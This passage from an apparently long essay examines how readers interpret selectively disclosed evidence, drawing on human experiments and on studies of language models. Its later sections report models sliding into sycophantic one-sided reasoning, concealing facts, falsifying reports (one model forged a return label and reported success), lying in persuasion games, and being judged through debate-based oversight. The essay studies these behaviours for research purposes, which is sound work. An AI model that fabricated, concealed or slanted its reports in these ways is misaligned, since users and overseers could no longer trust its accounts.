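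The question worked better than the help Jin and colleagues gave in the five-number game, where receivers saw how often senders had hidden each number but guessed no better. This may be because Brenner's students had to judge the missing side themselves. A foundation could easily adapt the question by asking each committee member to rate the case against a project before scoring it. The students had an advantage over the committee, though, because they lacked arguments but had all the facts. A committee member could not work out from the tutoring memo that half the tutors had quit.

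### Faint praise

Readers sometimes hold an omission against a writer. A reference that praises only a mathematics applicant's manners will probably harm his chances. Harris, Corner and Hahn tested this in *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009) with 95 students in Cardiff. The students read an application to study mathematics at university from a fictional pupil, James. They rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place, read a reference, and rated him again.

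One group read a reference from the teacher who had taught James mathematics throughout his last two years at school. It said that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart", and the group's ratings of him fell. Another group read the same words from a tutor who met James once a term, and their ratings did not change reliably. A third group read the teacher's strong praise of James's mathematical ability before the remark about punctuality, and in this group the remark raised his ratings.

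The explanation Harris and colleagues give is the inference from silence in a different form. A referee can say that James is good at mathematics, say that he isn't, or say nothing about it. Silence should lower the reader's opinion whenever

P(says nothing | good at mathematics) < P(says nothing | not good at mathematics)

Suppose the teacher would fail to mention ability in 10% of references for good mathematicians and 60% of references for poor ones. Silence about ability then has a likelihood ratio of 1/6. If punctuality counts slightly in James's favour, with a ratio of 1.2, the whole reference has a ratio of 0.2, and a reader who began at even odds ends up 17% confident that James is a good mathematician. The tutor knows little about James's mathematics, so he might not mention ability in 80% of references for good mathematicians and 85% for poor ones. That ratio is 0.94, so his silence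 barely changes the reader's odds.

In *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013) describe faint praise as an inference from critical missing evidence. They compare a referee who would have mentioned ability to a railway timetable. Timetables list every stop, so if Oxford isn't listed, a traveller can conclude that the train doesn't stop there. They call this completeness "epistemic closure" and allow it to come in degrees.

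The students' estimates broadly fit this account. Of the 62 who read only the weak reference, all but four gave probabilities that satisfied the inequality, and none of those four lowered their rating. Ratings calculated from the estimates correlated at 0.43 with the actual ratings, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The students also gave their estimates after rating James, so some may have been justifying their ratings. The difference between teacher and tutor was also fairly weak, and reached significance only in a one-sided test.

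The third group shows the limit of this kind of scepticism. When the teacher praised James's mathematics, readers took the rest of the reference at face value. Likewise, a committee that finds the expected reading gain in the tutoring memo is unlikely to wonder about staff turnover.

### When a weak argument backfires

A weak argument can lower belief in its own conclusion even when no particular topic is missing. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman called this the "weak evidence effect" in *When good evidence goes bad* (2011). In one of their questions, described by Brown University (2011), people judged how likely it was that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some first read that a bill passed by the Senate offered buyers a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than people who had not read about the credit, although others who saw only the sentence about the credit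 considered it positive evidence.

The effect also appeared when people had money at stake. Participants could take $10 for certain or get $30 if a predicted event happened, such as a Republican victory in the 2010 House elections or milk going off by a given date. People who had read a weak reason to expect the event, such as a half-hour power cut to the fridge, were less willing to bet on it.

Fernbach and his co-authors think that people who are told of one cause concentrate on it and forget the others, while people who are told of none think of their own, which are usually more convincing. A sceptical reader might instead reason that anybody with a better argument would have used it, but the abstract of *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* says that one of the experiments ruled out this explanation. The milk example also supports the co-authors' view, because a power cut isn't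 an argument that somebody chose in order to persuade.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, argue that inferences about the speaker matter as well. In their "Stick Contest", a judge decides whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more than 5 inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer", and the other if the judge says "shorter". Both contestants see all five sticks, and each shows the judge one.

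This is the selection problem with a pool of five and a capacity of one. Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any length in the range, and the "longer" contestant shows a 6-inch stick. If she picked it at random, the other four should average about 5 inches, and the chance that the five sticks average more than 5 inches is 58%. If she showed her longest stick, the other four are all shorter than 6 inches and should average about 3.5, and the chance falls to 4%. A sceptical judge would treat any stick shorter than about 7.7 inches as evidence against her.

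Barnett and colleagues' model covers the ground between these two cases. The speaker chooses among her true pieces of evidence with

probability of showing u ∝ (a naive listener's belief in her claim after seeing u)^β

where β measures how hard she is trying to persuade. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows, she becomes certain to show her strongest piece. The listener applies Bayes' theorem to the evidence with this speaker in mind. A weak piece counts against her because a speaker with something stronger would probably have shown that.

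To test the model, 723 people first said which stick each contestant would choose from a set of five, and then acted as the judge. When the first contestant showed a stick only an inch on her side of the midpoint, the response depended on what people expected of her:

| What participants expected a contestant to show first | Share of participants | Average belief in her claim after a weak stick (50 = neutral) |
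|---|---|---|
| Her strongest stick | 67% | 34.7 |
| A weaker stick | 33% | 50.1 |

Only people who expected to be shown the strongest stick counted the weak one against the speaker's claim. Barnett and colleagues' model predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if people simply forget about alternatives. But the study measured expectations without manipulating them, so people's expectations and judgments could both reflect some other difference between the groups, such as how carefully they were thinking. The model fit the data best overall, but its lead over a model that ignores the speaker was small relative to the uncertainty.

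Even the people who expected the strongest stick corrected only partly. They averaged 35, whereas a full correction under the equal-lengths assumption gives 4. The best estimate of β was 2.26, which describes a mild persuader. A naive judge would put the chance of "longer" at 80% after a 9-inch stick and 50% after a 5-inch one, so a speaker with this β who held both sticks would show the 9-inch one only about three times as often. Receivers in the urn game also discounted the evidence too little, even though they knew the sender had chosen it.

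The two explanations may both be right, for different texts. Under either one, the effect occurs only when the writer presents something weak, so it gives readers little protection against a skilled writer. An officer who presented three strong findings would never trigger it, but her opponent might. Sloman suggested that a politician could undermine a position by drawing attention to the weakest argument for it. A reader who took that argument for the best available would mark the position down unfairly.

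### What sets off the inference

Readers of the mathematics teacher's reference knew roughly what a good reference would contain. The judges in the Stick Contest knew what each contestant wanted, and could see on a fixed scale that six inches was weak evidence from someone trying to show that the sticks were long. In both experiments, people could see that the evidence was weaker than a motivated writer should have been able to produce.

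Knowing the writer's motive doesn't seem to be enough to correct for one-sided prose. Brenner's students knew that a plaintiff's lawyer argues for the plaintiff and that they hadn't read the other side, but the arguments they did read were respectable. The bias was largest when both sides had strong arguments, which is also when the missing side matters most, though this pattern rests on only six cases.

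A committee member who reads three good findings is in much the same position as those students. He knows that the officer wants the money, but none of the findings is weak enough to make him wonder why she didn't offer a better one. If the memo opened by saying that the tutors were always punctual, he would probably ask about the pupils. Readers who respond in this way penalise writers who have weak material or choose badly from what they have. They will often fail to notice when a writer reports three excellent findings and leaves out seven damning ones.

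### Mentioning an objection and answering it

Communication researchers have compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which also raise an argument against the writer's conclusion. Meta-analyses by Mike Allen in 1991 and Daniel O'Keefe in 1999 both found that two-sided messages tend to persuade slightly better than one-sided ones if they refute the objection, and slightly less well if they only mention it. O'Keefe found that advertising was an exception to the second result.

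Merely mentioning an unfavourable finding usually makes a rationale less persuasive, which suggests that many readers hadn't already assumed the missing findings were unfavourable. In the example of the memo with unlimited room and a file of ten findings, a sceptical reader does assume this. When the officer reports three favourable findings, this reader counts three for and seven against, which puts his probability at 0.03. If the officer adds one unfavourable finding, the count and the probability stay the same. A naive reader's probability drops from 0.93 to 0.84.

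Another possible reading is that people take an unanswered objection as a sign that the writer has no answer. That would be a sensible inference, and it would lower belief even among readers who already knew the objection.

A refutation gives the reader some information. If the officer writes that half the tutors quit but that she replaced each of them within a week, the committee learns about both the problem and the remedy. But she would naturally choose objections she can answer well, so the objections in a persuasive memo are chosen as selectively as the findings.

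### Omissions in machine explanations

Language models now produce many of the rationales that people read. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed each of 800 online workers a picture and a short description of one social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either intact or altered to contain a single flaw.

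| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| A step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers missed the omission about 60% of the time. Some also reported errors in intact reasoning, so the omission raised the rate of error reports by only 24 percentage points, less than half the increase from a contradiction. Park and colleagues say omissions left agreement and trust largely unchanged, although the fall in trust is statistically significant. They suggest that readers can point to a contradiction but can detect an omission only by noticing that something is missing.

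The result is at most indirect evidence about selective disclosure, because Park and colleagues deleted a sentence that *supported* the verdict and smoothed over the join. The equivalent in the tutoring memo would be deleting the statement that the pilot pupils and the waiting-list pupils started with the same reading scores. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a reader may fill the resulting gap in the argument without noticing, because the missing step seems obvious. If an officer leaves out the tutors, however, her argument still reads as complete.

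The wording of the question weakens the comparison further. Workers had to say whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and someone who noticed a missing step might not have called it that. The experiment is better evidence that people rarely notice gaps in an explanation than that they fail to suspect hidden facts. A missing contrary fact is probably even harder to notice, but the experiment didn't test this.

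According to results in an appendix, workers mostly agreed with verdicts that matched the answer in the researchers' dataset and disagreed with verdicts that contradicted it.

| | Error reports: intact | Error reports: step missing | Trust: intact | Trust: step missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict matched the dataset | 4% | 31% | 4.45 | 3.72 |
| Verdict contradicted it | 27% | 48% | 1.97 | 1.98 |

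When the verdict matched, the missing step lowered trust by 0.73, about twice the overall figure. When it didn't match, trust was already so low that it could hardly fall further. The overall result of "almost unchanged" therefore averages a moderate fall and no change. The second row also shows that more than a quarter of workers reported an error in sound reasoning when it led to the less popular conclusion. People seem to look harder for flaws in explanations they disagree with, much as the receivers in Hagenbach and Saucet's experiment were less sceptical when scepticism would have been unflattering.

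Tone also affected how often workers reported errors. They reported errors in 50% of explanations phrased with words like "might" and "perhaps", and in 41% of those phrased with words like "definitely", but they trusted both kinds about equally. A writer who sounds sure may therefore get less scrutiny without seeming any more trustworthy.

A reader who doubts an explanation can also check the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on a model's verdicts about eight factual claims or call for more research. Each verdict came with two source documents that participants could click to open. Participants considered the documents the most useful information available, whether or not the model's advice was correct. They used the documents less often when the model also gave a written explanation, but turned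 to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

Checking the source documents only when an explanation looks bad makes sense if bad explanations look bad. A well-chosen set of true findings doesn't, so readers with this habit may leave the documents closed when they most need them. Even if they opened them, they would discover the selection only if one of the documents contained the contrary evidence, and someone else had chosen both documents.

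## Language models as writers and readers of rationales

Park and colleagues created the gaps in their explanations by deleting steps from a model's reasoning, but models also write one-sided reasoning on their own. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found examples while studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person asking. They gave six models about 6,000 multiple-choice questions. Half, such as mathematics problems, had a correct answer, and half were matters of judgement, such as whether to report a colleague who does private work in office hours.

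Each model first answered a neutral version of the question. Feng and colleagues then added a hint towards a different answer, either from the user ("I think the answer is B") or from a Stanford professor, and counted how often the model switched to it. They did this once with models that answered directly and once with models that reasoned step by step first.

Reasoning usually made the models harder to sway. Qwen 2.5, a small open model, switched from a correct answer to the professor's 84% of the time when it answered directly and 21% of the time when it reasoned first. Reasoning made Claude 3.5 Sonnet easier to sway. On roughly 2,900 judgement questions where the user had given a hint, it switched 41 times when it answered directly and 649 times when it reasoned first.

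Three doctoral students read 200 passages of reasoning that ended in a suggested answer and noted the flaws in how each one supported it. GPT-4o turned their notes into a list of flaws and then labelled the remaining passages. Its labels matched the students' fairly well (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On questions with a correct answer, the most common flaw was a sudden jump, where the reasoning supported a different answer or none and the model then gave the suggested one. On questions of judgement, the most common flaw was one-sidedness, where the reasoning listed only the advantages of the chosen option or only the drawbacks of the other.

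In one example, a novelist is disturbed that he enjoys writing torture scenes that his book needs. The user thinks he should stop. Qwen lists five considerations, all in favour of stopping, including his mental health, the harm to readers and his professional responsibility. It mentions that the scenes are crucial to the story only in a subordinate clause of a sentence suggesting that he may have become desensitised.

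This is a smaller version of the officer's memo, but the evidence that sycophancy *causes* one-sidedness is weak. Feng and colleagues classified only passages that had ended in the suggested answer. A model that recommends stopping without any hint may list the same five considerations. If so, the one-sidedness would come from defending a conclusion, regardless of who suggested it. GPT-4o also had to name a flaw in every passage, because its list of labels had none for sound reasoning. The classified passages came from three small models from 2024.

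Across all the questions, reasoning written with a hint was almost the same in length, vocabulary, sentence structure and tone as reasoning written without one, so a reader would struggle to tell them apart by style.

### Missing causes and missing evidence

If a model recommends stopping because the user wants to hear it, and then lists only reasons to stop, it has left out both the user's influence on its answer and the case for carrying on. The user's influence corresponds to the officer's friendship with the founder, and the case for carrying on corresponds to the finding about the tutors.

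Researchers have studied the first omission much more. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, review experiments in which the text a model writes before answering omits factors that changed the answer. They compare the model to somebody solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses his memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time before he forgets. He will write whatever helps him continue, which may not explain to a bystander how he got there. In another of their examples, a program computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and needs all of these numbers to work out the next one, 42. But the numbers don't explain 42, because they don't show the formula.

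An experimenter can check whether a rationale omits a cause of the model's answer by changing something in the prompt, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the rationale mentions what she changed. To check for omitted evidence, she needs a list of the considerations on each side so she can count how many the rationale includes. A rationale can pass one test and fail the other, as with the officer's memo.

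Feng and colleagues looked at cases where reasoning had steered a model away from the answer a hint suggested, and found that the written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint. Failure to mention a hint therefore doesn't show that the model followed it.

They also cut the reasoning off at ten points and measured which answer the model favoured at each. When a model switched only after reasoning, it first favoured its original answer and gradually shifted towards the suggested one as the reasoning continued. In these cases, the one-sided text may have helped produce the decision, unlike the memo an officer writes for a decision the director has already made.

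It is also unclear whether such text has a reader in the sense the theory requires. Levy and colleagues point out that some training methods reward only the final answer and don't constrain the text before it. This gives the model no incentive to make the earlier text persuasive, whereas the explanation in its final answer is written for a reader. But the inference is the same for a person who reads either text, as it was with the sincere officer.

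### Counting what a model leaves out

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading output from language models. All 50 test whether a model makes things up, but only nine test whether it leaves out relevant facts, and three touch on statements that are true but misleading.

Selective disclosure falls between the last two groups. Shi and colleagues classify ignored alternatives as omission, and selective evidence and played-down counter-evidence as true but misleading statements. The gap exists because a tester needs only the truth about a claim to mark a model down for making it up, but has to specify what the model should have said to mark it down for an omission. Shi and colleagues suggest adding a second version of each factual test to check whether the model reports all the relevant facts. This would be easy for the programme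 officer's memo, because the file of ten findings already lists the relevant facts.

A record of everything the writer knew can serve the same purpose. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) had nine models carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, and compared each model's report to the user with a log of what it had seen and done. Each of the 477 tasks puts pressure on the model, such as a usage limit or a threat to replace it. In one task, a model had to forward a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One model told the user so. Another wrote its own "return label", sent that instead and reported success, and it got a higher score for completing the task than the first model did.

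A model acting as auditor looks for three kinds of misleading report. Falsification is making a claim that the log contradicts. Equivocation is using evasive wording about a problem the writing model had already seen. Concealment is leaving out an important fact the writing model knew, in a report that implies completeness or should have included the fact. Unlike the committee, the auditor can use the log to see exactly what the writing model had available.

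Falsification was the most common kind of misleading report for most of the models that misled users. Concealment made up a larger share for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and outnumbered falsification in the few cases from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Among the runs where it could reach a verdict, the auditor found few misleading reports from GPT-6 Astra and none from Claude Opus 5. This is encouraging for current models, but the test covers only their reports of their own actions. A model that admits it could not forward a label may still write a one-sided case for a grant. The auditor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models tested.

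### MixTalk

The MixTalk game in *Verification Required* tests language models as both sender and receiver. The sender knows the values of 12 or 24 attributes, each from 0 to 4. The receiver can check half of them with a tool and has to rely on the sender's claims for the rest. In the recruitment version, the receiver can check an applicant's coding score but not her teamwork. Other versions concern insurance claims and used cars.

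The sender claims values for as many attributes as it likes, truthfully or not, and adds a short statement in ordinary prose. The receiver may make two to eight checks, depending on the version, and some of the tools are unreliable. The receiver then has to estimate every attribute, including those the sender didn't mention.

The sender loses points for each claim it makes, and the receiver loses points for each check. On some attributes the sender gains when the receiver's estimate is correct, and on others it gains when the estimate is high. If a reliable tool contradicts a claim, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion. Both players know these rules, and the receiver knows that the sender has seen every value.

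The sender is even instructed to give plausible reasons for what it leaves out, such as that it is private or not available yet. This is the excuse from Dye's model, "I have nothing to show", but in this game the receiver knows it can't be true.

Five models played both roles, and each pairing played 90 episodes in each size of game. The table shows the share of attributes omitted, weighted by how much each attribute matters to the sender. The last two columns are ratings from head-to-head comparisons, averaged over both game sizes, where higher is better.

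| Model | Omitted, 12 attributes | Omitted, 24 attributes | Rating as sender | Rating as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 50% | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 9% | 54% | 1.38 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17% | 54% | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 77% | 0.64 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.07 |

GPT-4.1 mini behaved most like the programme officer. It never misstated a value, checkable or not, but it left out about half of what it knew. With 12 attributes, it earned 0.47 points per episode as a sender. Kimi, which lied freely, was the best sender with 0.53. With 24 attributes, receivers caught Kimi's lies more often, and Grok overtook it.

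*Verification Required* describes skill as a sender and skill as a receiver as "largely inverse". This is true of the first four models in the table, whose ranking as senders is nearly the reverse of their ranking as receivers (a rank correlation of −0.8). With GPT-4.1 mini included, the correlation is 0.1, close to zero. With so few models, the pattern could easily be due to which ones were tested.

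The most relevant result comes from a variation with a single pairing, Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When claims were free and the receiver had no tools, Grok invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of anything Grok disclosed, Grok mostly stopped inventing things and instead disclosed only the favourable attributes. The receiver's estimates were most accurate in this version, so showing it the true values helped. But like the penalty for lies, this changed how the sender slanted its message without removing the incentive to do so.

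### How the receivers treated omissions

A receiver that understood the game would be wary of an attribute the sender hadn't mentioned. *Verification Required* measures this with a "pessimism" score:

pessimism = sum over omitted attributes of (average value before the message − receiver's estimate) × importance

A receiver that ignores omissions scores about zero because it keeps expecting the average. With 12 attributes, the five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10. With 24 attributes, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini scored between −0.02 and 0.

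The score is a sum, so it should be compared with how much the senders left out. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. The five senders omitted 28% of the attributes by importance in the small game, so a receiver that assumed the worst about every omission would score about 0.14. In the large game they omitted 59%, and the same receiver would score about 0.30. Both figures would be four times as high on the original scale of 0 to 4. On the 0-to-1 scale, receivers seem to have partly corrected for omissions in the small game but hardly at all in the large game, where they had far more omissions to be suspicious of.

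The receivers didn't believe everything the sender told them. In the small game, they departed from claims that carried 42% to 56% of the total importance. They were apparently far more suspicious of the sender's claims than of its omissions, much like the online workers who noticed contradictions but missed gaps.

However, assuming the worst about omitted attributes would have been a mistake in this game. Senders lost points for making claims, so a sender might leave out an attribute because mentioning it wasn't worth the points. On some attributes, the sender also wanted the receiver to be right, so it had no reason to hide a low value. If half of the omitted attributes were of this kind, the ceiling would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, even before accounting for omissions made to save points.

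The receiver's instructions may have affected its score in an even simpler way. They were to fall back on the default value for any attribute about which it had "no relevant information". A model that didn't treat silence as information would follow this literally and score zero, but so might a model that would have been suspicious of silence without this instruction.

Two other features of the game lower the score. Some attributes tend to go together, so a receiver that confirms a good service record may raise its estimate of a car's reliability, which can cancel out a reduction for silence. The receiver also gets full marks for accuracy whenever it catches a lie with a reliable tool, so it has a strong reason to examine the claims but little reason to think about the omissions.

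The variation with Grok and GPT-5 mini is harder to explain away. *Verification Required* reports that the receiver judged omissions more harshly as the sender's claims became less trustworthy. It should have been most suspicious of omissions when the sender could not lie about what it disclosed, because omission was then the only way to hide a low value. The receiver seems to have reacted to a general impression of dishonesty rather than to the reasons for a particular omission. However, this is limited evidence from one pair of models, and claims may still have carried a cost.

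Researchers tried to make Grok a better receiver by adding two habits of the most successful receivers to its instructions, namely how often to check each kind of claim and how many checks to make in total. In the large game, this raised Grok's payoff as a receiver by 6.5%, mostly because it spent less on checks. Its estimates were about as accurate as before, so the new instructions did not solve the problem.

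All five models have since been superseded, and GPT-4.1 mini was already dated when the tournament took place. Newer models may well be better at interpreting what a rationale leaves out. Rerunning the tournament with a rewritten instruction about default values would be a reasonable way to test this.

### How far a message moves a model

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) draws on Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which a sender commits in advance to a rule for releasing information and the receiver knows the rule. In the experiment, one model writes a message to increase another's support for a claim from online debates or a similar source. The receiving model rates its position on a seven-point scale, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", before and after reading the message.

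DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive sender tested, moved a small Llama receiver by 0.23 points with a single message and by 1.27 over three rounds. Other receivers moved much further. The next table compares DeepSeek-R1 with a small untrained sender of 3 billion parameters.

| Receiver | Tiny sender, one message | DeepSeek-R1, one message | Tiny sender, three rounds | DeepSeek-R1, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
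| Llama 3.1 (8B) | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 1.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| Mistral (7B) | 1.21 | 1.48 | 1.34 | 1.81 |

When the writer sent one message, the choice of reader mattered more than the choice of writer. One writer moved Mistral by 1.21 points but barely affected Llama, and using DeepSeek-R1 as the writer instead moved Mistral only 0.27 points further.

The average change in a reader's estimates is evidence of how naive the reader is, even if nobody knows which claims are true. In the memo example with three slots and a file of ten, the sceptical committee raises its estimate to 0.62 when it sees a full page of favourable findings, which happens for 81% of projects. For the other 19%, its estimate drops almost to zero. The average is still 0.50, where the committee started. This must hold for any reader who correctly anticipates the writer, because such a reader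 can't expect in advance to be persuaded. A naive committee that reads the same memos ends up at 0.85 on average.

By this test, Mistral looks naive. Mistral had no information that somebody would argue for the claim until it read the message, but a sceptical reader in that position would still discount an advocate's arguments, and the reader's average position would hardly move. The test isn't conclusive here, because a position on a seven-point scale is not a probability, the arguments may have been better than a fair reader would expect, and a sycophantic model may agree with whatever it read last. Cheng and You had 45 people review the Llama receiver's decisions, and the results suggested that it moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But reviewers who see only the messages can't tell what the sender left out, so their approval doesn't show that the receiver allowed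 for selection.

Cheng and You also argue that stronger senders disclose information more strategically. Their evidence is that successive messages from larger models resemble one another less. This could mean that larger models release their points one at a time, as the theory recommends, or that they repeat themselves less. It is hard to tell which without a fixed list of points.

After the tiny sender was trained with a reward for moving the Llama receiver, its effect on Mistral rose from 1.21 points to 1.45 with one message, although it had never been trained on Mistral. Training a sender to persuade one reader can evidently make it more persuasive to others, and the reward does not discourage leaving out the other side.

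### Adding up evidence from real trials

Readers must weigh the evidence on the page before they can correct for what is missing. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this first step in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They split records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London into pieces of evidence. A model judged how strongly each piece pointed to guilt or innocence and which pieces overlapped, and people recruited online largely agreed with its judgments.

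Six models then acted as the court. They received the evidence in three instalments, starting with either the most or the least incriminating pieces, and decided after each instalment whether to convict. The larger models updated in the right direction, and the order made only a limited difference. In trials where the pieces were roughly independent, their stated beliefs also correlated moderately with the results of Bayes' theorem. Smaller models were less consistent.

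So the larger models can do something like the naive reader's calculation. The experiment doesn't show whether they can do the sceptical reader's, because the court eventually saw every piece of evidence. In one trial, Ann Griffiths testified that George Gowens had torn a banknote from her hand, and that she had been sober enough for the magistrate to question her. A prosecutor with room for one sentence would choose the one about the banknote, and a court that read only that sentence should wonder what else she had said.

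Cheng and colleagues also found that large models could follow an unusual rule for revising beliefs if the prompt stated it explicitly. One of these rules was the formula for a partly cursed reader. Small models couldn't do this from a prompt, but training reduced their errors by 26.5% in cases different from those in training. If a prompt can make a model ignore evidence to a chosen degree, a prompt explaining how the writer picked her findings might make it discount them correctly. This is a guess, because none of the rules tested dealt with selection.

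### One advocate or two

In theory, an opponent with the same file and enough room can bring even a naive reader to the right answer. Researchers have tried this with reading comprehension, using advocates who can read a story and a judge who can't. The advocates quote from the story to support their answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), software marked every quotation that matched the text. As in the disclosure game, an advocate could leave out any passage but couldn't pass off an invented one as verified.

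When two models argued for different answers, model judges chose correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without those arguments, model judges were correct 48% of the time and human judges 60%.

The clearest early figures directly comparing one advocate with two come from a study with human advocates. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), the advocates showed judges short quotations from a passage. Judges were right 84% of the time with two opposed advocates and 74% of the time with a single advocate, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

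These judges were far from naive, since a judge who believed every lone advocate would have been right only half the time. They knew that the advocate might be defending the wrong answer, and such an advocate often has no strong evidence to quote. The weak evidence effect helped the judges here, but that help depends on the advocate lacking skill or material. When Michael and colleagues compared human advocates with less skilled models, the more skilled human advocates made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when only one side was presented. The theory predicts this as a sender gets better at finding favourable points.

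Other studies have also found an advantage in having a second advocate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found this advantage on every kind of task it tested with models as judges, as long as the lone advocate's side was assigned at random. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two opposed AI advisers than after consulting one.

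These results support asking for a second memo, but they don't isolate the effect of exposing omissions. An opponent in a debate can produce a passage the other side left out, attack the other side's logic, or explain that a genuine quotation means something else, and the extra accuracy could come from any of these. It didn't come from more reading in Michael and colleagues' experiment, since the debates were about a third shorter than the sessions with a single advocate.

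The lone advocates also differed from most writers of rationales in that the judges knew half of them were wrong. A person who asks a model for advice usually assumes that it chose its answer because the answer is good, and so has less reason to ask what evidence it left out.

### An experiment with a known file

MixTalk included omissions but combined them with lies, costs and shared interests. The persuasion experiments had no fixed list of evidence, the Old Bailey court eventually saw all the evidence, and the debates didn't vary how much evidence an advocate could choose from. A cleaner test of selective disclosure would use the design of the urn game, with sentences in place of the lettered balls.

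The experimenter would write files of findings about invented projects, so that no model could know the answers from its training. She would first show readers each finding alone, to measure how much it changes their beliefs. The reader would then see a memo with three favourable findings and a sentence about how the writer had chosen them. With the probabilities from the memo example, the correct belief would range from 0.93, if somebody drew the three at random, to 0.03, if the writer had ten findings and room to show them all. A reader who gave the same answer every time would be naive by definition, because only the sentence about how the findings were chosen would change.

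After reading the best three of ten, most readers would probably give a figure between the correct one (0.62) and the naive one (0.93). A model that gave 0.80 would be 58% of the way from the correct figure to the naive one, compared with the 40% that Jin and colleagues found for students who saw a blank. Having people read the same memos would show whether models make the same mistake as people or a different one.

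A wrong belief could come from bad reasoning about the writer or from bad arithmetic. To tell which, the experimenter could ask the reader what the missing findings are probably like. She could also give some models a calculator. In another version, she would tell the reader only that the file holds either three or ten findings, with equal probability. This version is the closest to ordinary reading and is likely to be the hardest.

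An experimenter could use the same files to test models as writers. Suppose a file has three favourable and seven unfavourable findings, and the form has three slots. A writer who picked at random would list all three favourable findings in about one memo out of 120, so a model that did it regularly would clearly be selecting them. The instructions could ask for a fair summary, for the strongest case, or for reasons to put on record after the director has approved the grant. With ten slots, the model could leave out unfavourable findings only by leaving slots visibly empty, so the experimenter could see whether it still omits them when the omission shows. Some files should also contain one unfavourable finding that matters more than all the others, because a fair writer with three slots should include it.

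The Old Bailey records could supply a more realistic version, because they are already divided into pieces and rated for strength and overlap. A model acting as prosecutor would choose three pieces from a trial with a known number of pieces, and another model would judge the case from those three. Pairing every writer with every reader, as MixTalk did, would show whether a model that selects evidence shrewdly as a writer also suspects selection when it reads, which the students in the five-number game mostly failed to do.
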